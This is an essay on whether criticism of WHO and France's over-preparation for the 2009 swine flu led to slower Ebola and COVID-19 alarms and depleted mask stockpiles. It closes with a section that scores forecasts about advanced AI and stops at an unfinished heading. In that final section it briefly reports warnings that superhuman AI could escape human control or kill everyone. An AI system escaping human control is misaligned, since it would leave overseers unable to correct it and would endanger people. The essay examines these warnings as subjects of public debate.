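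The Associated Press obtained internal WHO emails and other documents, and CBS News published its account as *Political considerations delayed WHO Ebola response, emails show*. On 4 June Lucien Manga, a WHO scientist, emailed Sylvie Briand, head of the department for pandemic and epidemic diseases, to say that senior staff in Africa had proposed declaring an international health emergency. Briand argued against it. On 10 June Briand, her superior Keiji Fukuda and others sent Chan a memo advising that a declaration, or even a meeting of an Emergency Committee, "could be seen as a hostile act". Chan declared the emergency on 8 August, nine weeks after Manga's email. Nearly 1,000 people had died by then, and the final toll was more than 11,000.

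Officials gave several reasons for holding back. *Between Securitisation and Neglect* (Honigsbaum, 2017), a historical study that draws on the same documents, reports that Briand thought a declaration would oblige WHO to issue recommendations that might hurt the affected countries without helping public health. She called it "a last resort". Guinea's government wanted to reassure foreign mining workers and would share figures only for confirmed cases. The pilgrimage to Mecca in October was another concern, because the government would have had to answer to a largely Muslim population if Saudi Arabia had restricted travel.

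Nobody mentions the 2009 pandemic in the passages that the Associated Press and Honigsbaum quote. Fukuda had more reason than most to remember it, because he had defended WHO before the Council of Europe's parliamentarians in 2010. Yet his argument to Chan was about whether the affected governments would keep cooperating with WHO.

WHO denied that politics played any part. Its spokeswoman, Margaret Harris, told reporters that people had misread the documents, according to CTV News. Officials wrote in internal talking points that people constantly crossed the borders between Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone, so spread among those countries had not justified a global alarm. They had waited to see whether the virus would threaten countries further away, which happened in July, when a sick passenger flew from Liberia to Nigeria. This is hard to reconcile with the June memo, in which Fukuda and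 his colleagues warned that cases might soon appear in Mali, Ivory Coast and Guinea-Bissau. The criteria for an emergency depend on the risk of international spread, so WHO did not have to wait for the flight to Nigeria.

The worry about trade had some basis, however. After the declaration, more than 40 countries imposed restrictions that went beyond WHO's advice, which made it harder to get staff and supplies into West Africa. A government that expects such restrictions may hide its next outbreak. Briand told the Associated Press that declaring an emergency in a developing country was like signing "a death warrant".

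### Other explanations for the delay

In the spring, many experts outside WHO also thought the outbreak would soon end. About two dozen earlier Ebola outbreaks had caused only 2,200 infections and 1,500 deaths in total. David Heymann, a veteran of several of them, said at a meeting in London in May that the virus was too virulent to keep spreading. Pierre Rollin, an Ebola specialist at the CDC, returned from Guinea that month believing that cases had peaked. The official counts supported this view. Liberia had reported no new case since 9 April, and Guinea never recorded more than 50 a week in May. Honigsbaum thinks these figures were almost certainly misleading, partly because frightened people were avoiding the treatment centres.

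This explains the calm in May much better than it explains June and July. By early June the outbreak had become the largest on record, passing one in Uganda that had infected 425 people, and by late July the three countries were recording more than 250 new cases a week. The CDC activated its emergency operations centre on 9 July, a month before WHO's declaration. The two decisions aren't equivalent, because activating a centre in Atlanta wouldn't offend anyone in Guinea. But the CDC still took until July to activate it, even though it had not spent 2010 defending itself, as WHO had, against charges of inventing a pandemic.

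Peter Piot, a co-discoverer of the Ebola virus, put most of the blame on WHO's regional office for Africa. "And they didn't do anything," he said in an interview reported in CityNews' *World Health Organization admits it botched handling of Ebola* (2014). In a draft internal account, WHO acknowledged that the heads of its country offices in Africa were "politically motivated appointments". The head of the Guinea office had refused to help get visas for a team of Ebola experts. This helps to explain the poor response on the ground, but the proposal to declare an emergency came from Africa in June, and WHO headquarters in Geneva turned it down.

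WHO was also short of staff. Its outbreak department had shrunk by about a fifth in 2013, and at a meeting on 2 June one of its scientists said it was "overwhelmed with outbreaks". Polio had returned to several countries, and MERS, a coronavirus disease found mostly in the Arabian peninsula, had infected nearly 700 people. A staff shortage can delay a field team by weeks, but it is a weaker explanation for the late declaration, because that required only a committee meeting and a decision by Chan. Still, overworked managers may have missed how serious the messages from Africa were.

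The IHR made the decision harder by offering only two options, declaring an international health emergency or not declaring one. WHO's internal grading system, introduced after 2009, gave officials more choice. It let them raise Ebola to grade 2 in April and send more experts without alarming Guinea's trading partners. Honigsbaum associates this system with the "false alarm" of 2009 and describes it as an attempt to make WHO's decisions more transparent. If the two are connected, the 2009 pandemic may have influenced the 2014 response by giving officials a quieter alternative to a declaration. But WHO would probably have needed a system like this anyway, since it also had to respond to a growing number of wars and natural disasters.

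### Had 2009 scarred WHO?

Piot suggested in the same interview that the criticism over swine flu might have scarred WHO, but he was guessing about an organisation he did not work for at the time. The Ebola Interim Assessment Panel (2015) provides better evidence. Chan appointed this group of outside experts to review the response, and they interviewed senior WHO staff. In May 2015 they wrote that it was "still unclear" why early warnings had not led to an adequate response, according to Medical Xpress' *Experts denounce WHO's slow Ebola response* (2015). Their final report, two months later, listed the earlier criticism over H1N1 among the causes of the delay.

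The backlash was one of many factors the panel named, alongside reluctance to challenge governments, worries about trade and a lack of good data. The panel grouped these under WHO's own "politics/dilemmas" and separately listed problems in the affected countries, in WHO's culture and in the wider world. It did not say who had mentioned H1N1 or how much it had mattered. It also wrote that critics had attacked WHO for declaring an international health emergency in 2009. Most of the anger had been about the move to phase 6 seven weeks later, though Chan and her staff may not have cared about the distinction.

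Other writers are more confident that the backlash slowed officials. *Learning from Ebola Virus* connects WHO headquarters' relaxed reaction to the Ebola outbreak in March 2014 with past accusations that Chan was alarmist. *Lack of Cultural Competency in International Aid Responses* attributes WHO's hesitation to a retreat from active disease control into writing guidelines, and says the "overreaction" to H1N1 sped up that retreat. But it dates the start of the retreat to 2006, three years before the pandemic.

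Chan had also declared an international health emergency over polio in May 2014, a month before Briand and Fukuda advised against one for Ebola. This suggests that 2009 had not left her afraid of declarations in general. But an official afraid of another 2009 might well have declared the polio emergency and waited on Ebola, because polio was an unusually safe choice. Nobody was likely to accuse WHO of inventing the disease, a vaccine already existed, and the declaration protected an eradication campaign that WHO had been running since 1988.

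It is therefore plausible that the backlash delayed the Ebola alarm, though only one well-informed panel supports this claim and none of the published emails do. Officials were already reluctant for other reasons, and fear of more criticism probably made them more so. Without the backlash, Briand would still have expected a declaration to hurt Guinea, and Fukuda would still have worried about its government. The backlash explains at most part of the nine weeks, and there is no good way to estimate how much.

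### COVID-19

WHO's Emergency Committee first met about the new coronavirus on 22 and 23 January 2020. Its members were divided, with some thinking it too early to declare an emergency when few cases were known outside China. The committee asked WHO to consider an intermediate level of alert. It met again on 30 January, and Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, Chan's successor, declared an international health emergency that day. An independent panel that reviewed the response concluded in May 2021 that the outbreak had probably met the criteria for an emergency by 22 January, according to Health Policy Watch's *Sweeping Report on COVID Pandemic*.

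An eight-day delay matters when an epidemic is growing so fast. But the committee's all-or-nothing choice and incomplete information from China are enough to explain it, without the backlash over the 2009 pandemic. On 30 January there were still fewer than 100 known cases and no deaths outside China. If officials had been badly frightened of raising a false alarm, they would probably have waited longer.

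WHO did not call COVID-19 a pandemic until 11 March, when there were more than 118,000 cases in 114 countries. Ashley Fox, a health policy researcher at the University at Albany, wrote that by then most of the public already believed that a pandemic was under way. In late February Tedros had said that the word did not yet fit the facts and might cause fear. Of everything in WHO's handling of COVID-19, this caution most resembles a reaction to 2009, when the same word had caused so much trouble. But Tedros's stated concern was that the public might panic or give up trying to stop the virus. The delay also had no legal effect, because WHO had already abandoned the six phases and its formal alarm had been in force for almost six weeks.

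Some governments made little use of those weeks. The UK's public inquiry into the pandemic called February 2020 a "lost month" in which ministers did little despite clear warning signs, according to The Doctor, the British Medical Association's magazine. At the hearings, the inquiry's counsel, Hugo Keith, asked whether swine flu had "led to concerns about overreacting", The Independent reported. Heather Hallett, who chaired the inquiry, instead found in her first report that the mild 2009 pandemic had "lulled" the UK into a false sense of security, according to BBC News' *How the UK planned for the wrong pandemic*. In the 2011 pandemic plan, officials assumed that a new virus would spread whatever anyone did and have mild effects, so they prepared to limit the damage and gave little thought to stopping the virus.

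Hallett was describing complacency, which can cause delay even when officials don't fear blame. A complacent minister expects the next virus to be mild because the last one was, whereas a minister who fears blame may expect a disaster and still wait for proof. The mildness of the 2009 pandemic could have made officials complacent even if Wodarg and Flynn had said nothing. Fox makes a similar argument about governments in general. People judge a new threat by the examples they remember most easily, and many remembered swine flu as an overreaction.

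*COVID-19*, the full report of the 2021 review by the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, lists the 2009 pandemic among several outbreaks that led to new efforts to strengthen health security, and adds that these efforts fell far short of what was needed. This doesn't rule out some lasting caution at WHO, but the case that the backlash delayed its COVID-19 alarm is weak, because it rests on a short delay and a reluctance to use one word, both of which have other explanations. The evidence that 2009 made British planners complacent is stronger, because it comes from a public inquiry with access to documents and witnesses.

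### Other alarms since 2009

WHO's leaders still gave strong warnings in 2013, when any general timidity caused by the backlash should have been clearest because the memory was fresher. That spring a new avian influenza virus, H7N9, began to infect people in China, and in April Fukuda called it one of the most lethal influenza viruses yet seen. In May Chan told the world's health ministers that the MERS coronavirus was "a threat to the entire world". Both had been the main targets of the criticism in 2010. Neither virus went on to cause a pandemic.

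Giving a speech is easier than declaring an emergency, and WHO did not declare one for either virus. But it did convene an Emergency Committee on MERS in July 2013, when only about 80 cases were known. The committee advised against a declaration, which was reasonable enough because the virus spread poorly between people outside hospitals. Less than a year later, with more than 400 cases of Ebola, Fukuda and his colleagues advised Chan that even convening a committee could seem hostile. Fear left over from 2009 does not easily explain why they were bolder about MERS than about Ebola, but the politics of West Africa might.

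The time from laboratory confirmation to a declaration has varied enormously since 2009.

| Outbreak | Laboratory confirmation | Emergency declared | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1N1 | 23 April 2009 | 25 April 2009 | 2 |
| Ebola, West Africa | 22 March 2014 | 8 August 2014 | 139 |
| Ebola, eastern Congo | 1 August 2018 | 17 July 2019 | 350 |
| COVID-19 | 9 January 2020 | 30 January 2020 | 21 |
| Ebola, Congo and Uganda | 15 May 2026 | 17 May 2026 | 2 |

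These outbreaks grew at very different speeds, so the figures don't measure how willing officials were to raise the alarm. Still, the longest wait came a decade after the swine flu pandemic, under a Director-General who had not led the response to it. The Emergency Committee had advised three times against declaring an emergency in eastern Congo, partly because members feared that other countries would close their borders. Briand had raised much the same objection in 2014, and it was evidently enough to delay an alarm even without the backlash over 2009.

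After the Ebola epidemic of 2014, officials also knew that a late alarm could bring as much blame as a false one. In the formula above, this raised *D* and lowered the threshold. In February 2016 Chan declared an emergency over birth defects in Brazil while scientists were still unsure that the Zika virus was causing them. In July 2022 Tedros declared one over mpox although the committee had not reached a consensus. The criticism over Ebola probably offset much of any caution that the swine flu backlash had created.

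The 2026 declaration was faster still. On 15 May, WHO's Regional Office for Africa learned that a laboratory in Kinshasa had confirmed Bundibugyo virus, a rare species of Ebola. Within two days, Tedros had consulted the health ministers of both countries and declared an emergency. At a WHO briefing on 20 May 2026, he noted that no Director-General had declared one before convening an Emergency Committee. Health Policy Watch reported that the scale and speed of the outbreak had persuaded him. Countries had also amended the IHR to add a higher level, the pandemic emergency, and Tedros stated in WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) that the outbreak did not meet its criteria. He could therefore raise an alarm without implying that the whole world was in danger, which Chan had found very difficult in 2009.

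The early alarm did not contain the epidemic. By 17 November countries had reported more than 11,000 cases and 5,400 deaths to WHO. Bruce Aylward, who led WHO's Ebola response in 2014, argued that an earlier declaration would not have solved that crisis by itself either, while Matthieu Kamwa, a former WHO doctor, insisted that it would have saved lives. Both may be right, because a declaration saves lives only if it brings staff, money and treatment beds in time.

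## Did the backlash shrink stockpiles and budgets?

When WHO declared an emergency over COVID-19 on 30 January 2020, France's strategic stock held about 100 million usable surgical masks and almost no respirators, the tighter masks that protect the wearer. In 2009 it had held nearly two billion surgical masks and respirators combined. By March, French nurses and family doctors were treating patients without proper protection. Many people blamed the country's mockery of Roselyne Bachelot, who had bought masks and vaccine on a huge scale as health minister in 2009. They thought it had taught her successors not to over-prepare.

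In *Évaluation des politiques publiques face aux grandes pandémies*, Senators Deroche, Jomier and Vermeillet (2020) tested this story against the health ministry's letters and emails. Their report came from a Senate inquiry that could demand documents and hear witnesses under oath. The inquiry's chair, Alain Milon, had written the Senate's 2011 report on the cost of the H1N1 campaign.

### How the respirators ran out

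France began building its mask stockpile in 2005, when planners feared H5N1. It bought surgical masks, which catch the droplets a sick person coughs out, for patients and their households, and FFP2 respirators for health workers, police and customs officers. The target was a billion of each. For surgical masks, planners assumed that up to 30% of the population would fall ill and that each patient would need a box of 50.

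| | Surgical masks | FFP2 respirators |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | up to 1 billion | 700 million |
| 2012 | 730 million | 500 million |
| 2016 | 750 million | 0.7 million |
| End of 2019 | 100 million | under 1 million |

The earliest figures are uncertain. A former director general of health put the stock of surgical masks in 2009 at 796 million, while Bachelot claimed 2.2 billion masks of both kinds combined. But the two stocks clearly shrank at different times and for different reasons.

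Older respirators expire after three years, and those bought from 2009 expire after five. To keep 700 million respirators that last five years, a government has to buy 140 million a year. If it stops buying, nothing seems to happen at first, but the stock disappears within a few years without anyone deciding to get rid of it. France placed its last large order, for 408 million, in July 2009, and deliveries continued until the end of 2011. The state then destroyed its respirators as they expired, including 233 million in 2015.

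The ministry first decided not to buy more respirators in early 2012. In 2010 it had asked the Haut Conseil de la santé publique, its expert advisory council, what kind of stock to keep, because hospital staff had hardly used the respirators during the pandemic. They had kept only 48 million of the 180 million handed out. The council answered in July 2011 that respirators should go mainly to health workers at high risk, and surgical masks to most other people. It also recommended that the state stock both. In January 2012 the director general of health proposed waiting until 2014 to buy more respirators, since there were still about 500 million. The minister's office agreed.

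In May 2013 the Secrétariat général de la défense et de la sécurité nationale (SGDSN), the prime minister's security staff, issued a new doctrine on protecting workers from dangerous respiratory diseases, which left each employer to decide whether to stock masks for its own staff. The health ministry took this to mean that hospitals would buy their own respirators and that the state no longer needed any, so it never placed the order planned for 2014.

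Deroche and colleagues reject that reading. The doctrine was not binding, was addressed mainly to private employers, and did not call for the state to give up its reserve. The ministry also never checked whether hospitals had bought enough. In February 2020 it learned that hospitals in three regions had less than 15 days' supply. Self-employed doctors and nurses had no employer to buy masks for them, and most had no minimum stock of respirators.

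### The surgical masks and the decision of 2018

The surgical masks lasted longer because most of them, 613 million bought in 2005 and 2006, had no expiry date. In 2014 a new European standard limited the bacteria allowed on a mask. The ministry asked that year whether a laboratory could test the old stock, but it did not formally order the tests until April 2017. The results arrived in September 2018 and showed that the masks failed, particularly on filtration and breathability.

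On 30 October 2018 Jérôme Salomon, the director general of health, ordered all 613 million destroyed. He asked for 50 million new masks to replace them, and another 50 million if money allowed. His staff knew that at least 63 million of the remaining masks would expire in 2019, so the first 50 million would not have kept the stock even at its new, lower level. Santé publique France, the agency that managed the stock, did not place the order until the following summer.

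Salomon's department had already decided that it no longer needed a billion masks. It wanted a smaller stock that hospitals would use up and the state would keep renewing, backed by manufacturers who could deliver quickly in a crisis. But it had not found those manufacturers. When it asked the industry in October 2018, one company replied. With twelve weeks' notice, that company could make 8.2 million masks a month in an emergency, but France could have only 15% of them, so getting a billion would have taken nearly 70 years.

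Meanwhile, a group of experts had given Santé publique France advice that implied a stock of about a billion masks. In February 2019 Salomon pressed the agency's head, François Bourdillon, to reword the advice before publishing it. He wrote that he wanted to avoid hasty decisions that could put them in difficulty, "including on the budget". Bourdillon objected that experts had to remain independent, then gave way. The published version still described a need for a billion masks but didn't specify how many to stock. Until January 2020, nobody told the health minister, Agnès Buzyn, how few masks were left.

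In the Sénat's *Santé publique : pour un nouveau départ* (2020), a summary of the inquiry, the senators blamed the shortage directly on Salomon's decision and, more broadly, on choices made throughout the 2010s. They calculated that restoring the stock to a billion masks in 2018 would have cost €27 million, or about three cents each. The same masks cost €450 million during the crisis.

Some of the condemned masks may have been better than the tests suggested. About 360 million had not yet been incinerated when the pandemic began, and the defence ministry's laboratory found that samples filtered almost as well as new masks. But the state eventually judged only 141 million of them fit for the public without reservations, so keeping them all would not have solved the problem.

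### What happened to EPRUS

Until 2016 the stock belonged to EPRUS (Établissement de préparation et de réponse aux urgences sanitaires), an agency of about thirty staff that bought and stored emergency supplies and ran a reserve of health workers. Xavier Bertrand, health minister from 2005 to 2007 and from 2010 to 2012, had created it on the model of FEMA, the American disaster agency.

Delattre (2015), in *L’Établissement de préparation et de réponse aux urgences sanitaires (EPRUS)*, a report for the French Senate's finance committee, found that EPRUS's subsidies had fallen by 56% between 2011 and 2015, to €25.8 million, and that the value of its stocks had halved since 2010. General austerity was part of the background. According to the Senate's budget report for 2015, the state's whole programme for prevention and health security shrank by 2.5% in 2014 and 5.8% in 2015, and the report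 for 2016 records a further cut of 2.4%. EPRUS's subsidies fell far more than that, so the cuts must also have had a cause specific to the agency.

Delattre writes that EPRUS needed less money each year because it was still spending what remained of the large sum it received in 2009. He also cites tighter management and the ministry's decision not to renew some stocks in full. The backlash is another possible explanation, but funding would have fallen from its emergency peak after any pandemic, with or without a backlash.

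In 2016 the government merged EPRUS with two larger agencies to form Santé publique France. Bertrand called this the fatal blow, because an independent agency could resist pressure from officials and accountants. Marisol Touraine, the minister who carried out the merger, told a hearing in the lower house that the small agencies had been scattered and too weak to have influence (Assemblée nationale, *Audition de Mme Marisol Touraine*, 2020). Saving money was one aim, since the Assemblée nationale's budget report for 2015 lists the merger under restructuring to reduce costs. Bourdillon was told to cut staff by 10%, then discovered that the three agencies had already lost 10% of their staff between 2010 and 2014 (Assemblée nationale, *Audition de M. François Bourdillon*, 2020).

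The merger cannot explain the loss of the respirators, because almost all of them were gone by the time it took effect. It may have contributed to the slow handling of the surgical masks. Ten months passed between the ministry's request for tests and the contract with a laboratory, and another eight between Salomon's order for new masks and the purchase. A team that managed only emergency stocks might have moved faster, although EPRUS had also been slow with the tests between 2014 and 2016.

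### Did the treatment of Bachelot teach ministers to buy less?

Bachelot had reason to feel badly treated. Both houses of parliament investigated her purchases, and the police questioned her chief of staff after a referral from the Court of Auditors, which led to nothing. In the Assemblée nationale's *Audition de Mme Roselyne Bachelot* (2020), she testified that the mockery and accusations had been so violent and unjust that she could understand if some of her successors had been afraid. She said they might have decided that doing too much was riskier than doing too little. She would not say whether budgets had mattered, because she had left politics in 2012 and thought her successors should answer. Her testimony is good evidence of how she was treated, but she was guessing about how that treatment affected her successors.

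Bertrand, who succeeded her, was in a better position to know. He testified the next day, in the Assemblée nationale's *Audition de M. Xavier Bertrand* (2020), that after H1N1 people felt France had done too much and spent too much, and decided it was time to save money. As an example, he described an October 2011 debate in which a member of the finance committee proposed cutting EPRUS's grant. Bertrand opposed the cut and parliament rejected it.

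The example supports his argument less than he thought. In the passages from 2011 that he read aloud, he conceded that the times did not allow comfortable budgets and asked whether EPRUS could still renew its stocks, but he did not mention swine flu. The attack also failed, even though anger over the vaccine purchases was still fresh. And Bertrand himself told the Assemblée nationale that some of the later cuts happened because nobody needed to order more pandemic vaccine or vaccination kits once the pandemic was over.

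Bertrand also had a stake in the answer, because he had built the stock and left office with about 1.4 billion masks in it. He dated the real change to 2013, when his political opponents were in power. Touraine, who was minister in 2013, told the Assemblée nationale that she had only followed the doctrine of 2011, when Bertrand was minister. The senators accepted neither version. Both the council's 2011 advice and the SGDSN's 2013 doctrine allowed for a stock of respirators, but officials let it lapse.

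Two other Senate witnesses mentioned the backlash. Buzyn thought nobody had told her about the masks because H1N1 had left a "trauma" that made many officials feel they should not overdo things. This explanation was convenient for a minister who had not known what was in her own stockpile. Didier Houssin, who led the planning as director general of health from 2005 to 2011, is more persuasive. He said the government more or less abandoned that planning, partly for financial reasons and partly because France had been criticised for doing too much. But he left the post before the decisions that mattered, and "abandoned" is too strong, because Touraine kept up the stock of surgical masks, wrote a new emergency plan for the health system and supervised a pandemic exercise in 2014.

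Documents from the time point mostly to causes other than the backlash. In 2012 officials wanted to delay buying respirators because they had plenty, because experts had narrowed their use and because hospitals had barely touched them in 2009. Hospitals used so few because the pandemic was mild and the respirators were uncomfortable, and staff would have left them unused even if nobody had mocked Bachelot. In 2018 and 2019 Salomon wrote about the budget and about new ways of managing stocks. He is also unlikely to have thought France had prepared too much, since in 2016 he had warned Emmanuel Macron, then preparing to run for president, that the country was not ready for a major health crisis.

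Money probably mattered more than the price of a mask suggests. €27 million is only about 4% of what the H1N1 vaccination campaign had cost, but it is more than EPRUS received in subsidies in all of 2015. An official who wanted to spend that much at once would have had to ask for it and explain why the state should again buy hundreds of millions of items that it would probably burn. The memory of 2009 could well have discouraged people from asking, even if nobody mentioned it in an email. The backlash is therefore a plausible contributor to France's shortage, but almost all the evidence for this is what politicians and former officials said ten years later, when the shortage had made Bachelot look right.

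### WHO's budget

WHO made its cuts much sooner after the pandemic. In 2011 it faced a deficit of about $300 million and announced it would cut about 300 jobs at its Geneva headquarters, roughly one in eight. Its member countries approved just under $4 billion for 2012–13, over $500 million less than for the previous two years. In 2013 they roughly halved the budget for outbreaks and crises, from $469 million to $228 million for 2014–15. These cuts left the outbreak department short-staffed when Ebola reached West Africa.

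The timing fits the financial crisis just as well as it fits a backlash. Most of WHO's income came from voluntary contributions, and several large donors were cutting their own spending. WHO also received most of its money in dollars and paid its Geneva staff in Swiss francs, which had risen sharply in value. Many member countries wanted WHO to do more about cancer, diabetes and heart disease, and they expected donors to pay for emergencies as they arose.

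There is little sign that the backlash caused the cuts at WHO, though it may have made it harder for WHO to defend its emergency staff. Influenza would have been the obvious target if governments had been punishing WHO for H1N1, but the annual assembly that approved the smaller budget in May 2011 also adopted a new framework for pandemic influenza. Under it, vaccine and drug manufacturers and other companies that use WHO's network of influenza laboratories together pay about $28 million a year, most of it for preparedness. Even WHO's critics at the Council of Europe had asked for stable funding for the organization.

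### American respirators

The United States also ran out of respirators, though it had no scandal like France's. In 2009 its Strategic National Stockpile sent out about 85 million N95s, the American equivalent of the FFP2. The government never replaced most of them, and in early 2020 the stockpile held about 12 million.

American politicians complained in 2009 mainly that the vaccine arrived late and that there was too little of it. No US health secretary was widely ridiculed for buying too much. The United States still failed to restock its masks, so a country can neglect its stockpile without that kind of ridicule.

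Austerity was partly responsible. Congress capped federal spending in 2011, and the stockpile's annual budget fell by about a fifth between 2010 and 2013. The budget had recovered by 2018, but the respirators were still missing. The managers had given priority to drugs and vaccines that no company would make without a government buyer, such as those against anthrax and smallpox. Hospitals bought masks every day, so it seemed safe to assume that the market would provide them. French officials made much the same assumption in 2018. The assumption failed in both countries because China made a large share of the world's masks and needed them at home. Bertrand's Chinese counterpart had warned him of this in 2005.

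### Britain kept its worst case

Heather Hallett's first report for the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, published in 2024, is the best evidence outside France that the mildness of the 2009 pandemic harmed preparation. Despite the false sense of security she described, British planners still feared influenza, but they failed to imagine that a coronavirus could do as much damage. The government's 2019 risk assessment allowed for up to 820,000 British deaths in an influenza pandemic, more than the 750,000 in the 2007 plan. It allowed for about 200 deaths from a new infectious disease other than influenza.

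Hallett also found that the government had never properly updated its 2011 pandemic strategy. A large exercise in 2016 exposed serious gaps, but officials had closed fewer than half of them by the time COVID-19 arrived, partly because ministers had moved staff to prepare for leaving the European Union without a deal. These failures could have happened without any embarrassment over unused vaccine.

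The British stockpile fell in value from £831 million in 2013 to £506 million in 2019, according to the Guardian's calculation from the health department's accounts. The total included antivirals, so it does not show how many masks had gone. Many of the masks that remained were past their original expiry dates, and there were no gowns, which are little needed for influenza. The decline coincided with austerity, and witnesses at the inquiry disagreed about the effects of austerity. David Cameron and George Osborne, the former prime minister and chancellor, argued that cutting the deficit had left the country better able to pay for a crisis, while representatives of doctors and trade unions said that it had weakened the services that had to respond.

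### The swine flu programme of 1976

An earlier American false alarm gives some idea of how long such damage lasts. In February 1976 a soldier died at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, from a swine influenza virus that seemed related to the 1918 virus. Tests showed it had infected about 230 others at the base. In March President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole country, and Congress provided $135 million.

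The virus never spread beyond Fort Dix. The government vaccinated more than 40 million people between October and December, then stopped the campaign because some recipients had developed Guillain–Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis that is usually temporary but can kill. The vaccine caused about one extra case for every 100,000 people vaccinated. Newspapers called the programme a fiasco, and the new administration dismissed David Sencer, the CDC director who had recommended it. This was a worse embarrassment than Bachelot's, because a pandemic did occur in 2009.

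It seems to have had a limited effect on vaccination in general. In 1977 the same government department began a campaign to vaccinate children, which raised coverage among school entrants to more than 90% within a few years. Influenza vaccination among older Americans remained low during the 1980s but rose from about 30% in 1989 to about 65% a decade later.

Pandemic planning took longer to recover, or at least to attract money. A federal committee began revising the national plan in 1993 and was still working on it ten years later. Then H5N1 spread through Asia, and in November 2005 President George W. Bush asked Congress for $7.1 billion. Congress provided most of it within eight months. France, which had not been through the 1976 fiasco, also began stockpiling in 2005, so the fiasco was probably no longer holding the Americans back by then.

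The 29-year gap is an upper limit on how long the false alarm did damage, and it comes from a single case. For most of that time no new virus frightened governments enough to test their willingness to spend, and they might have neglected pandemics just as much if Ford had done nothing. Besides caution, some officials had learned the more useful lesson of deciding separately whether to make a vaccine and whether to use it. Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg's 1978 study of the affair criticised the government for deciding both in a single step. In 2009 the United States ordered vaccine in the spring and left the decision to give it to people until later.

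Stockpiles recover more slowly than opinions because, even after people change their minds, someone has to request money for new purchases, usually when nothing seems urgent. France did not do so until the last week of January 2020. By mid-June it had ordered 3.9 billion masks for €2.8 billion.

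## Which warnings about advanced AI have missed, and which have come true?

The 2009 warnings were about a single virus, whereas warnings about advanced AI come from many people and cover many harms, from fake videos to human extinction. The best-known warnings are about artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system able to do roughly the full range of human cognitive work, and superintelligence, which would far surpass people. Critics often claim that warnings about advanced AI have repeatedly failed, but whether they are right depends a good deal on which warnings they count.

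### Dates, conditions and precautions

A dated forecast is a prediction that something will happen by a stated time. If someone forecasts AGI by the end of 2025 and it hasn't arrived by then, the forecast has missed, and people can see that without knowing anything about computers.

In March 2023 an open letter asked laboratories to pause work on systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Its signatories gave no date by which harm would come, though many people remember the letter as a prediction that the next models would be catastrophic. In May 2023 hundreds of AI researchers and company heads signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. That statement contains no date either.

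Precautions, such as holding back a model, are not predictions. People take precautions against harms they think unlikely, as British ministers did when they ordered vaccine for everyone.

Critics object that a conditional warning can never fail, because its supporters can always say the danger is further off. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, declines to say when anyone will build it. The warning would clearly fail if a company built such a system with today's methods and people stayed safely in control. Until then, the only evidence comes from weaker systems, and the two sides disagree about how much it shows about superhuman ones.

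Dated forecasts can also be hard to judge, because a single miss is only weak evidence against someone who gave AGI a 30% chance of arriving by that date.

### Who made the forecasts that missed

Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* (2026) lists 29 well-known people whose dated predictions about AI had failed by late August 2026. Twelve made their predictions in 2016 or later, mostly about cars, jobs, AI agents and AGI. Several had products to sell. Carlos Ghosn and Mark Fields, who ran car companies, promised self-driving vehicles by about 2020. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Keenable counts this as a miss because later estimates at large companies were around 25–30%, but notes that the share varies between firms.

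The list includes only misses, so it can't show how often forecasts fail. A fairer sample comes from the State of AI Report, an annual review that grades all its predictions. Of 69 made from 2018 to 2025, the editors counted 33 as correct, 13 as partly correct and 23 as wrong. They are grading their own work, but they publish their reasons.

Few of these people were warning anyone. Geoffrey Hinton is a harder case because he later became one of the most prominent scientists to warn that AI could escape human control. In 2016 he said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better than they could within five years, or perhaps ten. Bolt (2026) reports that Hinton has admitted the mistake, in *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do*, a column on the conservative website Townhall. Bolt takes the mistake as a sign that AI makes workers more productive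 without eliminating their jobs. It is a fair reason to distrust Hinton's predictions about employment, but it has little bearing on his later warning about control, which rests on a different argument.

Safety advocates have also occasionally given dates. *2025 in AI predictions*, a collection of statements from that year, quotes Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter, as saying that humanity had "about a year or two left" to decide whether to replace itself with machines. This prediction is hard to score because nobody will be able to say when the chance to decide ran out. The collection also quotes Kevin Roose, a technology journalist, who expected an AI company to claim, probably in 2026 or 2027, that it had built AGI. His prediction could come true even if the company's claim were false.

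### Elon Musk's dates

Nobody has given the public more dates for superhuman AI than Elon Musk, the founder of the AI company xAI.

| When Musk spoke | What he expected | By when |
|---|---|---|
| July 2020 | AI "vastly smarter than humans" | Within five years |
| April 2024 | AI smarter than any one human | Around the end of 2025 |
| January 2026 | AI smarter than any human | Possibly the end of 2026, and no later than 2027 |
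| August 2026 | AI better than people at anything digital | End of 2027 |
| September 2026 | AI better than people in all fields | End of 2027 or 2028 |

In *Elon Musk*, a 2020 interview in The Irish Times, Musk predicted that AI would be vastly smarter than people within five years. He added that this didn't mean "everything goes to hell in five years", but he thought things would become "unstable or weird". AI was not vastly smarter than people by mid-2025, so he got the date wrong, though his vaguer prediction has been more accurate.

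*Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year* (Morris, 2024) reported Musk's April 2024 forecast and noted that he had previously said 2029. According to BusinessLIVE (2024), Musk defined AGI in the same interview as smarter than the smartest human and expected it "probably next year, within two years". Both of those dates have passed. NDTV (2026) reported the third forecast, which Musk made at Davos, and its earlier date is a few weeks away. *Elon Musk Says AI Could Master Every Field By 2028* (Mehta, 2026) reports his most recent forecast.

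In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (2026), Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the AI industry, accuses Musk of quietly pushing back the date of the same prediction, and reporters of letting him do it. Marcus twice offered to bet Musk a million dollars and got no reply. He thinks Musk's forecasts serve to raise share prices. Morris also noted that Musk's dates tend to be early when he has a product to sell, and in 2024 Musk was raising money for xAI.

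Musk sells AI, but he had also warned about it by signing the letter calling for a pause. People can therefore easily blame safety researchers for the dates he predicted, which most of those researchers never endorsed.

### "AI 2027"

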